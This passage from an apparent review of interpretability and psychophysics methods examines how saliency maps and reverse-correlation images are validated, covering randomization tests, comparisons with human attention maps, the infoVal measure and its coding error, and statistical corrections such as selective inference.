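Hedström and colleagues proposed two repairs in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One averages the maps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them. In the earlier example, averaging 90 maps would raise the correlation from 0.1 to 0.91 and expose the useless method. But an averaged gradient describes the network's response to larger changes than the plain gradient does, so the repaired test evaluates a somewhat different map. The other repair randomizes the whole network and measures whether the maps become more complex. This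 avoids both randomizing layers from the top down and comparing two maps directly, though an increase in complexity doesn't show that the original map marked the right pixels.

### When similarity measures disagree

Two papers from 2026 show how much the result can depend on the measure. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) split a trained network into two networks that have only non-negative weights and whose outputs differ by exactly the original output. Their method, SplitLRP, applies LRP to this pair. For the randomization test, they randomized the weights of only the last three layers of VGG-16, which turn the detected features into class scores. The table shows the average similarity between the maps before and after randomization.

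| Method | HOG similarity | Rank correlation, signs kept | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| SplitLRP (four versions) | 0.994–0.998 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.45–0.56 |

SplitLRP's maps hardly changed by the first two measures, but by SSIM they changed more than those of the other methods. A loss of contrast alone could produce this pattern. For example, if the second map were the same as the first but with a quarter of the contrast, the rank correlation would be 1, but the SSIM term above would be only about 0.47.

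Preserving the lower layers can't explain a rank correlation of 0.999, since integrated gradients scored 0.10 on the same networks. Zimmermann and Loho attribute this correlation to the non-negative weights, which make the values passed back through the network so large that changes in the last layers have little influence. Yet one version of SplitLRP put its highest-scoring pixel inside the object in 87% of test images, compared with 46% for a random map. A method can therefore find objects well while depending very little on the layers that classify them.

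Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, randomized all the weights of small networks that classify medical images and compared the maps for 28 examples. RISE, the method that averages random masks weighted by the network's scores, gave these results:

- The cosine similarity, which treats each map as a long list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists, was 0.999.
- The rank correlation was −0.076.
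- The top 10% of patches in one map included 9.6% of the top patches in the other, where chance would give about 10%.

The maps appear identical by cosine similarity but unrelated by the other measures. Both results are possible because a RISE map consists of a large constant plus small variations. If the variations are about 3% of the average, two unrelated maps have a cosine of 0.999. Angelakis rightly treats cosine as unreliable for smooth maps whose values are all positive.

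But the low overlap could also come from sampling noise, so it doesn't prove that RISE depends on the network either. Angelakis used only 128 masks per map, while the original RISE experiments used thousands. On the trained networks, the maps had a rank correlation of 0.011 with the effect of covering each patch, compared with 0.001 for random scores. If the maps were mostly noise, two maps of the *same* network made with different masks might overlap no more than these did. Repeating RISE on the unchanged network with new masks would show whether they do, and any randomization test of a sampling method needs this comparison.

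### Shuffled responses and base faces

Psychophysicists can run the equivalent of the label test without retraining the observer. They keep the noise patterns and shuffle the responses across trials, so that the responses no longer depend on the noise. For the observer with the template $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and no internal noise, shuffling changes the expected map from $(1.28, 0.96, 0)$ to $(0, 0, 0)$. The standard error for each pixel is still about $2/\sqrt N$.

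The raw estimate depends on the observer's responses by construction, because it adds up noise patterns with signs set only by those responses. If the responses are unrelated to the noise, the patterns cancel on average. A digit or a face can therefore appear in the map only if the responses are related to the noise, or by chance, so the map still needs a significance test.

Replacing a network's weights with random ones is a different test from shuffling. The random network is still an observer with its own template, even if that template is meaningless, so reverse correlation should produce a map of that template rather than a blank map. If the map changes from one template to the other, this shows that it depends on the observer. A blank map after shuffling shows that the method adds no pattern of its own.

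Many studies of how people picture faces lose this protection. As *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* describes, a typical experiment lays random noise over a base face and shows it next to the same face with the noise inverted. The participant chooses the face that looks more threatening, for example, and the researcher averages all the chosen images. If $b$ is the base face, $n_t$ is the noise on trial $t$, and $r_t$ is 1 or −1 depending on the choice, the result after $N$ trials is

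$$\frac1N\sum_t (b + r_t n_t) = b + \frac1N\sum_t r_t n_t .$$

The result contains the base face whatever the participant chose, and only the second term depends on the choices. Someone who picks at random for 500 trials still produces a recognisable face, covered in a faint grain with about 4% of the original noise's standard deviation. Visible eyes, a mouth and hair are therefore no evidence that the method has captured anything from the participant's mind.

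Subtracting the base face restores the blank result for random choices, but researchers usually want to show other people the complete face and ask what they see. Leftover noise can then mislead these viewers. A chance dark spot near the corner of the mouth may look like a smile, though it would look like nothing on a plain grey background. The base face also affects the result by influencing the choices, because the same noise can make one face look threatening but not another.

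Image generators trained on faces make the problem harder to notice, because even meaningless settings can produce a realistic person. Shuffling the choices and processing them in the same way gives a fair comparison, as Caplette and Turk-Browne did with their generated pictures of objects. A recognisable picture is evidence only to the extent that it differs from those made from shuffled choices.

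The base face and the surviving outline of a digit are similar problems because both come from the picture itself rather than from the decision. The base face is added to the result, so a researcher can subtract it. But gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the image, so no correction to the map can recover the gradient where a pixel is zero.

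## Why agreement with people does not show faithfulness

Some researchers judge saliency maps by how closely they match maps of what people use. The match depends both on whether the network uses the same parts of the picture as people and on whether the saliency map correctly shows what the network uses, and neither is known. If people recognise a dog by its muzzle and ears, and the saliency map marks the same parts, the match alone doesn't show that the network uses them.

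*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) gives the example of a map that highlights a cat when the model relied on the litter box. A faithful map can also differ from what people attend to. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which makes maps for models that answer questions about pictures, describes a correct answer for which the map marked the surface and lines of a sports court, while people attended to the players. If the model did use the lines, the map is faithful in marking them.

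Suppose a saliency map has a correlation of 0.71 with a human map, and the network's true template has a correlation of $r$ with the same human map. The correlation between the saliency map and the template can then lie anywhere in the range

$$0.71\,r \pm \sqrt{(1-0.71^2)(1-r^2)}.$$

If $r$ is 0.3, the range runs from −0.46 to 0.88. The map is certain to correlate positively with the template only if $r$ exceeds about 0.70, so the network must already resemble people closely. Researchers usually hope to learn from the map whether the network does.

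### Clicktionary and its successors

In *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) collected human maps with an online game called Clicktionary. One player, the teacher, dragged a mouse over a photograph to reveal small patches of it to a partner, who began with a blank image and typed guesses until one was right. The researchers averaged the patches over many pairs of players to get a map for each photograph. Maps from random halves of the group had a rank correlation of 0.88 in an experiment with 46 players and 0.79 in one with 14.

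The researchers then made maps of the same photographs for VGG-16. Its LRP maps correlated at 0.33 with the human maps, and its sensitivity analysis maps at 0.03. Linsley and colleagues concluded that people and networks use different features. But both correlations are for the same network, so the gap between them must come from the saliency methods.

The human maps from Clicktionary are also limited because the teacher chooses which patches are visible, whereas Bubbles selects them at random. The maps therefore show what teachers expect to be helpful, and the only check on those expectations is their partners' success.

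A later game, ClickMe, produced human maps for ImageNet photographs. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) compared networks' maps with these and found that more accurate networks had less human-like maps. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that this trade-off remained after shrinking the maps by a factor of 16, so fine speckle alone doesn't explain it. The more accurate networks may rely on less human-like features, or the saliency method may describe those networks less well.

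### Training a network to agree

The 2022 paper also introduced the "neural harmonizer", a training penalty that pushes a network's maps towards human ones. Training with this penalty produced the closest match to human maps in the comparison. But a network can learn to produce human-like maps without changing how it classifies images.

Suppose a network gives an image the score $b$ for "7" and $-b$ for "1", where $b$ is the brightness of the bar. People instead rely on the stem, whose brightness is $s$. Adding $s-b$ to both scores changes no decision, for the reason Srinivas and Fleuret gave. But the "7" score becomes $s$, so its gradient marks only the stem and matches the human map perfectly.

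In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether this kind of training changes behaviour. They placed pictures of clothing on small photographs and added a shortcut that often appeared with the right label in training: a coloured square, a type of background or a colour cast. Then they used outlines of the clothing to steer the networks away from the shortcut.

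Penalties on the gradient maps improved the maps' appearance much more than the networks' decisions. They raised the share of importance that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Training on images with everything except the clothing removed raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points. Neither approach reliably made the maps better at predicting the effects of changes to the image.

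### Seventy-nine experiments on 25 images

*Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports 79 experiments with 7,810 participants, though according to the appendix this number counts completed tasks, and one person could do several. In 75 of the experiments, people rated how recognisable small patches were, judged whether a dot had moved, or reproduced a dot's position from memory. These tasks produced three maps for each of 25 images, and eye-tracking data from an earlier study supplied three more. The researchers combined the six maps into one that captured 53% of their variance.

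The researchers compared the combined human map with maps from a range of networks, blurring each network's maps by the amount that best matched the human data. The best match came from AlexNet, an early and fairly simple network, using guided backpropagation averaged over noisy copies of the image. Its correlation with the combined human map was 0.71, and was the same on images not used to choose the blur.

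Guided backpropagation methods had an average correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.27 for Grad-CAM and related methods. The type of saliency method accounted for 35.9% of the variation in agreement and the network's architecture for 25.3%. The training set accounted for only 1.5%, although some networks had learned to recognise objects and others scenes. What a network had learned to recognise therefore made little difference to how closely its maps agreed with people's.

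Guided backpropagation explains a network's decision poorly, because its maps partly recover the image and barely depend on the weights of the higher layers. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that a network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided map stayed almost the same. A person would see the same panda in both pictures, so the guided map would match what that person sees about equally well whether the network was right or wrong.

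Guided maps resemble an edge detector's output, but Nie and colleagues found that these maps leave out some of the background. Outlines with less background are a reasonable guess at where people look, regardless of the label the network gives.

Two other results from Langlois and colleagues support this explanation. First, they tested two older models that predict human attention from features such as contrast and enclosed regions, without classifying anything. These models matched the human maps about as well as the best network maps did, so a map can reach this level of agreement without a classifier. Second, they tested networks with built-in attention maps, which multiply the network's internal features and so take part in the decision. For one of these, ResNet-110, the built-in map had a correlation of 0.31 with the human map, compared with 0.68 for guided backpropagation on the ordinary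 version of the network.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tested guided backpropagation without involving people. It removed the highest-scoring pixels from every image and retrained the network, since removing important pixels should lower accuracy the most. Guided backpropagation did no better than an edge detector and worse than choosing pixels at random. The test may be too harsh, because, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out, a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. For example, it could recognize a panda from the shape of the hole left by the removed pixels.

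### How MAPS works

Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, compared behaviour as well as maps. They adapted 11 networks to recognise ten kinds of object and applied 12 saliency methods to each. They also made masked images, which keep only the highest-scoring pixels in a map and turn the rest grey. The procedure was as follows:

1. Pair each network with the one whose accuracy on individual images is most similar.
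2. For each saliency method, make maps for both networks and calculate their similarity, $1/(D + 10^{-8})$, where $D$ is the distance between the two maps. Treat this as the ground truth.
3. Make masked images from one network's maps, show them to both networks and correlate their accuracies image by image.
4. Check whether the methods that give similar maps also give similar accuracies.

For ResNet-50, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.70 at the best of 12 cutoffs for the number of visible pixels. If the measures were unrelated and the cutoffs were independent, the best of the 12 correlations would still average about 0.49. The masks overlap, so choosing the best cutoff probably inflates the correlation by less than this.

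Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image ranked first, with an average correlation of 0.73 between the two networks' accuracies. Deconvolution ranked last with 0.66, and guided backpropagation, a related method, ranked fifth.

The researchers then tested people, who saw a picture for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects it had shown. For comparison, they ran a Bubbles experiment with 50 random masks for each of 40 images. They showed each masked image 18 times, which took about 36,000 trials. Testing the resulting maps took roughly 10,000 more.

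Another 56 participants saw masked versions of the same 40 pictures, made using maps from ConvNeXt, the network whose accuracies best matched people's. With the noise-averaged gradients, people were still 84% correct when only 5% of the pixels were visible. The researchers also measured consistency, the correlation across images between accuracy on the masked and original pictures. It never fell below 0.40. When people saw the object without its background, they were 93% correct, but consistency was only 0.38.

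Some of the reported p-values don't match their statistics:

| Comparison | Reported | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt's match to people, best method against worst | t(5) = 1.888, p = 0.009 | 0.12, or 0.06 one-sided |
| ConvNeXt's match to people against that of Bubbles | t(5) = 0.432, p = 0.684 | 0.68 |
| People's accuracy, masked images against Bubbles | Wilcoxon statistic 0, p = 0.016 | 0.016 one-sided |
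| People's consistency, masked images against Bubbles | t(5) = 1.746, p = 0.07 | 0.07 one-sided |
| Map similarity and behaviour, ResNet-50 | r(11) = 0.70, p = 0.04 | 0.008 |
| Pairing of ResNet-50 with VGG-19 | r(8) = 0.74, p < 0.001 | 0.014 |

The last row may contain a misprint, because the pairing used 80 images and r(78) = 0.74 would give p < 0.001. The recalculated 0.008 in the row above isn't corrected for choosing the best cutoff.

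The first row matters most because it is the evidence that the better saliency method also made ConvNeXt's behaviour on masked images more like people's, and it is not significant at the usual 5% level. The masked images gave higher accuracy than Bubbles, but the advantage in consistency is uncertain. The result of p = 0.684 also doesn't show that ConvNeXt matched people as well as Bubbles did, because the test compared only six cutoffs on the same 40 images and could easily miss a real difference.

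### An edge detector as the thirteenth method

Suppose one network relies on the bar of a 7 and another on the stem. Their gradient maps, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, are correct and have a similarity of 0.71 on the scale MAPS uses. An edge detector does not depend on the network, so it gives the same map for both. The distance between those maps is zero, so their similarity is $10^8$, the highest possible score. Adebayo and colleagues used the edge detector as a warning, but it would come first in the ranking that serves as the ground truth.

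The behavioural step might not reveal the mistake, because both networks are tested on the same masked images. If edges are enough to identify an elephant but not an apple, both networks will tend to do well on elephants and badly on apples. Their accuracies will then correlate even if the networks normally use different features. The edge detector would score highly on both measures, so it would seem to confirm the procedure.

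The order of the real methods would also be surprising if the ranking measured faithfulness. Occlusion, feature ablation and feature permutation all measure how the output changes when part of the input changes. They ranked below every other method except the two versions of deconvolution.

### What the masked images add

People's accuracy on masked images still shows whether a method marks pixels that help them recognise the object. A method that always marked an empty patch of sky would give identical maps for any two networks, but nobody could recognise the object from its masked images. As the number of visible pixels decreased, people's accuracy fell more steeply with deconvolution than with noise-averaged gradients. The pixels picked out by noise-averaged gradients were therefore more useful, not just more numerous.

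Langlois and colleagues found something similar by showing people masked pictures for 200 milliseconds. People recognised a picture better with its own mask than with a rotated mask from another picture, and they did best with masks from guided backpropagation. Networks also classified a picture better with its own human mask than with another picture's.

These results show that the visible pixels contained enough information to recognise the object, but not that the network relied on them in the original picture. This is because a mask that hides one clue, such as the grass around a cow, can make the network switch to another, such as the head.

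An edge detector might produce good masks too, since outlines are often enough to identify an object. Neither study tested one. MAPS compared its images with ones made by Bubbles, deconvolution and cutting out the object, while Langlois and colleagues used masks from other pictures and other saliency methods. The shape of the visible area could also help people identify the object. Clicktionary restricted how teachers could place their patches, partly so that the patches wouldn't form a hint.

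Consistency is a stricter test than accuracy, but it doesn't depend only on whether a mask shows the parts of a picture that people use. A picture of a tiny, distant bird is likely to be hard with or without a mask, which raises consistency for any method. Removing a cluttered background can make a hard picture easy, which lowers consistency even if people use only the object. The low consistency for objects without their backgrounds is therefore weak evidence that people use something other than the object.

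### Maps as hypotheses about human vision

A saliency map can misrepresent what the network uses and still show which parts of a picture people use. When people reach 84% accuracy from 5% of a picture's pixels, that is a finding about human vision, regardless of how the mask was made. Researchers can therefore use networks to predict which parts of a picture people need, then test the prediction with a fairly small experiment. The main test of masked images in MAPS took at least 8,640 trials, far fewer than the Bubbles experiment.

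The approach was also tested on two macaques. Images masked using noise-averaged gradients made a network's behaviour match the monkeys' more closely than images masked using deconvolution did (one-sided p = 0.019). They also improved the network's predictions of activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects (one-sided p = 0.017). Both p-values are consistent with their test statistics.

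Such experiments can also provide evidence that people and a network share a strategy, if both succeed and fail on the same images under many kinds of mask, including masks made without the network. Among the 11 networks in MAPS, the more accurate ones had patterns of accuracy more like people's, with a correlation of 0.90. But in the ClickMe comparison, more accurate networks had less human-like maps. The networks may be reaching similar answers from different features, or the maps may be misleading. Finding out requires changing the marked pixels and measuring how the network responds, because more human data of the same kind can't settle the question.

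## Telling a map from chance

An observer who answers at random still produces a map. If a test marks every pixel more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, it will mark about 5% of them by chance, or about 205 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 map. Smoothing the map gathers the marked pixels into patches without lowering their number on average, and a patch near the mouth of a face is easy to explain after the fact.

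### Correcting for thousands of pixels

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive anywhere in the map below 5%. With 4,096 pixels, a pixel has to lie 4.37 standard errors from zero to pass, so weak signals are much harder to find. The observer who weights all 4,096 pixels equally needs about 26,000 trials to bring each pixel's expected value to two standard errors, and about 123,000 to bring it to 4.37. Averaging the map in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels leaves only 64 tests and lowers the threshold to 3.36 standard errors, which each block's expected value reaches after about 1,100 trials.

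Experimenters more often smooth a map with a sliding filter than with blocks. Neighbouring pixels then have nearly the same value, so the Bonferroni correction is too strict because it counts each pixel as a separate test. In 2005, Chauvin, Worsley and colleagues published a pixel test and a cluster test for smooth classification images, both based on the mathematics of smooth random surfaces.

The pixel test considers how high the tallest peak of a purely random map is likely to be. For a high threshold $t$, the chance that any part of the map exceeds it is roughly

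$$R\,\frac{4\ln 2}{(2\pi)^{3/2}}\;t\,e^{-t^2/2},$$

where $R$ is the area of the map divided by the square of the filter's width (measured at half the filter's height). For a 64 by 64 map and a filter 8 pixels wide, $R$ is 64. After small additions for the edges of the map, the two-sided 5% threshold is 3.89. This is lower than the Bonferroni threshold for 4,096 pixels but higher than the one for 64 blocks, because a peak can fall anywhere and not just in the middle of a block. In their work on brain images, Nichols and Hayasaka also show the limits of looking for an equivalent number of independent tests.

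In *An improved theoretical P-value for SPMs based on discrete local maxima*, Worsley (2005) notes that the Bonferroni correction is accurate for maps with little smoothing, and that the theory of random surfaces is accurate for maps with a lot. The paper offers a correction for maps between these two extremes.

The cluster test starts from a lower threshold and measures the size of each connected patch above it. A patch is significant if it is larger than chance would usually produce. This test is better at finding broad, weak signals, though it doesn't show which pixels within the patch carry them.

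Researchers must choose a filter, a test and, for clusters, a threshold. In *Quantifying the informational value of classification images*, Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019) point out that these choices reflect assumptions about the strength and spread of the signal. Trying several combinations and reporting the best one brings back the problem of multiple tests.

Researchers can also set a threshold with less theory by shuffling the responses, recomputing the map after each shuffle and recording its largest absolute value. After a thousand shuffles, the threshold is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed, and it automatically reflects how smooth the map is. If some trials contain a target, researchers should shuffle the responses separately for trials with and without it, so that the observer's accuracy stays the same. Nichols and Hayasaka found that such permutation tests improved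 substantially on random-surface theory for images with little smoothing and few observations.

### The length of a map

Brinkman and colleagues developed a test of the map as a whole, called *informational value* or infoVal. It is meant for experiments in which people choose between two noisy versions of a base face. The calculation has four steps:

1. Average the noise patterns that the participant chose. Square the value of every pixel, add up the squares and take the square root. This is the map's length.
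2. Simulate a participant who chooses at random between the same pairs of pictures, and compute the length of that map.
3. Repeat the simulation 10,000 times to find out how long random maps usually are.
4. Subtract the median random length from the real length, and divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the random lengths.

The estimate in the last step is 1.4826 times the median distance of the random lengths from their median. This equals the standard deviation if the lengths follow a normal distribution, and a few extreme values hardly affect it.

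A consistent participant produces a longer map because the chosen patterns have something in common that averaging doesn't remove. With white noise of variance 1 in each of 4,096 pixels and 1,000 trials, random choices give a map length of about 2.02, with a standard deviation of 0.022. A linear observer without internal noise adds 0.80 times its template to the average, which raises the length to about 2.18 and gives an infoVal of 6.8. If the observer weights all pixels equally, each pixel's expected value is only 0.4 standard errors from zero, so a test of individual pixels would probably find nothing.

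The pixel test is more sensitive when an observer uses a single pixel. After 50 trials, that pixel's expected value is 5.6 standard errors, well above the Bonferroni threshold, while the expected infoVal is only about 0.3. InfoVal is low because it is based on the length of the whole map, and the signal in one pixel adds little to that length compared with the noise in the other 4,095.

### A correction to the measure

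In the main simulation, Brinkman and colleagues had artificial participants choose the brighter of two noise patterns on 1,000 trials, making some proportion of the choices at random. They counted a map as containing signal if its infoVal exceeded 1.96. The false-positive rate was 4.8%, close to the intended 5%.

Then Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019), in *Comment on "Quantifying the informational value of classification images"*, found that the code didn't match the published formula. It left out the factor of 1.4826, which made a large difference to the results. It also added up the absolute values of the pixels instead of their squares, but this had little effect. The table shows the percentage of maps above 1.96 in the original simulation and in Schmitz and colleagues' corrected rerun.

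| Random choices | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 62.5% | 97.5% | 87.8% |
| 75% | 55.8% | 30.2% |
| 87.5% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 4.8% | 0.6% |

The original match with 5% was therefore a coincidence. Without the factor, the cutoff was only about 1.3 standard deviations, which would let through 9% of random maps if their lengths were normally distributed. But the distribution is slightly skewed and has a short upper tail, so only about 5% passed. With the correct formula, a cutoff of 1.96 is much stricter than it appears and misses more real signals.

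The manual for the software that most of these experiments use, *Reverse-Correlation Image-Classification Toolbox* (Dotsch, 2026), still links a cutoff of 1.96 to the 5% level. It is simpler to skip the standard score and count how many of the 10,000 random maps are at least as long as the real one. If fewer than 5% are, the map is significant at the 5% level, whatever the shape of the distribution.

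### InfoVal in real experiments

Brinkman and colleagues also tested 62 people in a laboratory and 89 online. Each completed 1,000 trials, with some participants choosing the face that looked more male and others the face that looked more female. The average infoVal was 3.9 in the laboratory, where 68% of participants exceeded the 1.96 cutoff, and 2.9 online, where 54% did. These figures come from the uncorrected code. Dividing by 1.4826 reduces the averages to about 2.6 and 2.0, so fewer people than reported would pass the cutoff.

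The rescaling doesn't affect how infoVal relates to other measures. Sixty-seven of the online participants repeated the task three to five days later, and infoVal accounted for 63% of the variation in how closely their two maps matched. Maps with higher infoVal also looked more clearly male or female to other people. Participants who typically took less than 750 milliseconds to answer tended to have low infoVal.

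Extra trials helped less online than in the laboratory, probably because people got bored. In another simulation with the original code, a participant who answered half of 300 trials at random exceeded the cutoff 99.8% of the time, compared with 74% for one who answered three quarters of 500 trials at random. Random answers make the average noisier and its signal weaker, so a longer experiment can produce a worse map.

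A high infoVal shows that the answers depended on the noise, but not that they depended on the trait being studied. The artificial participants scored well by choosing the brighter picture, and a real person who did the same would also score well, even if told to choose the more trustworthy face. A low infoVal can also be correct because, as Brinkman and colleagues note, someone with no clear mental image of a trait should produce a map with little signal.

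The same calculation works for a network that chooses between noisy pictures. It isn't useful for a plain gradient, because a plain gradient has no sampling noise. A network with randomized weights is a more relevant comparison in that case.

### When new people rate the map

In the second phase of many face studies, researchers average the choices of each group of participants into one face, then ask new people to rate the faces. If the raters find one group's face more threatening, the researchers conclude that the groups have different mental images.

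Cone and colleagues (2020), in *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure*, identified a flaw in this design. Even if both groups answer at random, leftover noise makes their averaged faces differ by chance, so the raters are right to see a difference. The usual statistical analysis tests whether other raters would see that difference too, but the researcher wants to know whether other participants from the same groups would produce it.

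For example, suppose the chance features of two faces shift the average rating difference by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and individual raters vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1 point. A test at the 5% level will then find a difference far more than 5% of the time, even though the groups don't really differ.

| Raters | False positives |
|---|---|
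| 20 | 24% |
| 50 | 40% |
| 200 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 84% |

More raters make the problem worse because they measure the chance difference more precisely.

A study of foreign students in Portugal shows how this can mislead. Bierwiaczonek, Waldzus and van der Zee (2021), in *The Neglected C of Intercultural Relations*, asked 118 students which of two noisy faces looked more typically Portuguese. They divided the students into three groups by how well they had adapted to life there, and made one face for each group. They expected ratings to become more positive as adaptation increased, but Portuguese raters rated the middle group's face most positively. A new sample of Portuguese raters did the same, and the researchers took this to rule out a spurious result.

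But both samples had rated the same three faces, so they could have agreed because of a chance feature of those faces. When the researchers repeated the experiment with new students and made new faces, the pattern disappeared.

Bierwiaczonek and colleagues discuss the error that Cone's group identified. They give two reasons to trust their main finding, that poorly adapted students have a more negative image of local people. The pixel correlations between the faces broadly fitted their predictions, and they repeated the study. In all three sets of faces, raters gave the best-adapted group's face higher positive ratings than the worst-adapted group's. That is encouraging, but all three sets would favour the predicted direction by chance one time in eight. The researchers get much smaller p-values in their combined analysis because they treat seven samples of raters as separate evidence, although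 those raters judged only three sets of faces.

They also asked the 154 participants in the second study to choose the most typically Portuguese of the first study's three faces. People tended to choose the face made by students whose level of adaptation was similar to their own (correlation 0.18, p = 0.03). This is better evidence than the ratings, because a chance difference between the faces would not by itself make people's choices depend on their own adaptation.

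A more general solution is to make a face for each participant and treat both participants and raters as random samples. But individual maps are noisy, and Brinkman and colleagues warn that many are unreliable at the usual 300 to 500 trials. Researchers can also repeatedly shuffle participants between the groups, make new averaged faces each time and have people rate them. If the groups really differ, the original difference in ratings should be unusually large compared with the shuffled ones.

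### User studies with a few saliency maps

The same mistake is possible when people rate saliency maps. Suppose 200 people compare two saliency methods on five photographs. Suppose also that one method's average advantage varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that people's average preferences vary with a standard deviation of 1 point.

Counting only the variation between people gives a standard error of 0.07. The correct standard error for a claim about photographs in general is $\sqrt{0.5^2/5 + 1^2/200}$, or 0.23. Recruiting 2,000 people instead of 200 would reduce it only to 0.22, but using 50 photographs instead of five would reduce it to 0.10. If the methods are equally good on average, the usual test with 200 people and five photographs will find a significant difference between them about 55% of the time.

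If all the maps come from one trained network, the study also can't show whether people would prefer the same method on another network. A general claim about networks requires testing several, just as a general claim about photographs requires testing many.

### P-values for a highlighted region

A researcher may also want to test a region that a saliency map highlights in a single image. This is difficult because the region was already selected by searching the image for something unusual.

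Suppose an image has 100 pixels containing only noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the "salient region" is the brightest pixel. An ordinary test at the 5% level will find this pixel significantly different from zero 92% of the time. *Selective inference* corrects for searching for the brightest pixel by comparing the result only with images in which the search would have picked the same region. If the brightest pixel has a value of 2.6 and the runner-up 2.3, the ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.005. But we would have tested this pixel only if it exceeded 2.3, and 43% of random values above 2.3 are also above 2.6, so the corrected p-value is 0.43.

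*Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) applied this idea to class activation mapping (CAM), the precursor of Grad-CAM. The study used a network to detect tumours in brain scans and defined the salient region $M$ as the pixels whose CAM score exceeded a threshold. It then compared this region with the same part of a reference scan from a healthy person.

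To test the average brightness of the region, the method gradually changes the difference $z$ between the two averages and leaves everything else about the scans fixed. It then finds the set $\mathcal Z$ of all values of $z$ for which CAM would highlight exactly the same region. The corrected p-value is

$$p = P\big(|Z| \ge |z_{\text{obs}}| \;\big|\; Z \in \mathcal Z\big),$$

where $z_{\text{obs}}$ is the actual difference and $Z$ is the difference that noise alone would produce. Finding $\mathcal Z$ is possible because the network consists of straight-line pieces such as $\max(x, 0)$. Each CAM score is therefore a series of straight lines as $z$ changes, and a computer can calculate exactly where it crosses the threshold.

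In simulations with images of pure noise, the corrected test kept false positives at about 5%, while the uncorrected test did not. A Bonferroni correction also limited false positives, but it had to account for all $2^n$ possible regions in an image with $n$ pixels, which left little power to detect anything.

Correction raised the p-values for three tumour-free brain scans from 0.03 to 0.46, from 0.00 to 0.43, and from 0.00 to 0.78. For two scans with tumours, the corrected p-values were still below 0.002. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the test is right on real scans.

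Following the network through every straight-line piece can take a long time. In *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference*, Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023) reduce the work by calculating upper and lower limits for the p-value during the search. The search can stop once both limits are on the same side of 5%.

### What the p-value refers to

Miwa and colleagues assume that each scan consists of a true signal plus Gaussian noise with a known variance. If $s_i$ is the true signal at pixel $i$ of the patient's scan and $s_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the signal at the same pixel of the reference, the hypothesis behind the values of 0.03 and 0.46 is

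$$s_i = s_i^{\text{ref}} \quad\text{for every pixel } i \text{ in } M.$$

Their other test uses the weaker hypothesis that the two signals have the same average over the region. A p-value of 0.46 means that noise could easily explain the difference between the two scans in the highlighted region, once we allow for how CAM chose it. The network may still have used the region, because neither hypothesis is about the network's output.

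A network may classify a scan as healthy because a certain area looks normal. That area should match the healthy reference, so the p-value will usually be large even if the decision depends entirely on that area. A suppressor variable can have the same average in both scans and still influence the output. Conversely, a rule that highlights the same square in every scan, without using a network, will get a small p-value whenever a tumour happens to lie in that square.

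The test can also reject the hypothesis when there is no tumour. Two healthy brains differ in shape, so their true signals won't be equal at every pixel, and with little noise the test will detect this. The result therefore depends on the reference scan as well as the map.

The test in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) needs no reference because it compares two parts of the same recording. It is designed for graph neural networks, which process data as points joined by links. In the paper's example, 28 electrodes record brain activity for one second after a person sees a picture. The researchers cut the recording into ten time windows, which makes 280 points, and link neighbouring electrodes and successive windows. They rescale the CAM scores to run from 0 to 1, then compare the points scoring above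 0.7 with those scoring 0.3 or less.

The null hypothesis is that the true average voltage is the same in both sets of points. In simulations, the corrected test again held the false positive rate at 5%, while the uncorrected test did not. The corrected test also gave a small p-value for an example recording with a known response to the picture, and a large one for a recording without a response. The method still requires a network that is piecewise linear or can be approximated by one that is, and Nishino and colleagues say that graph transformers don't easily meet this requirement.

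The test's guarantee holds however badly the network was trained. That is useful for finding real brain responses, but it also confirms that the test assesses the recording, not whether the network learned anything sensible.

A test of reliance has to use the network's output. Miwa and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Burns, Thomason and Tansey that compares a model's prediction with the predictions expected after replacing part of the input. To keep the number of tests manageable, the method tests only regions picked by a person or an object detector. Miwa and colleagues object that picking regions from the same image being tested reintroduces selection bias.

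Shiraishi and colleagues point out that splitting the data, with one part to choose a hypothesis and the other to test it, doesn't work for a single image. Reverse correlation avoids this problem because its randomness comes from noise that the experimenter adds and can generate without limit. The experimenter can use one set of noise patterns to choose a region of the image, then test with new patterns whether noise in that region changes the network's answers.

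## Auditing a decision system with reverse correlation

A map can pass every test against chance and still explain very few of an observer's decisions. The "aba"/"ada" map described earlier showed a well-known speech cue, yet its predictions beat a constant guess by only about one percentage point. An auditor can measure how much of a system's behaviour a map accounts for by using it to predict decisions that weren't used to make it. Judging whether the score is good is harder than making the predictions, and psychophysicists have developed two checks that help.

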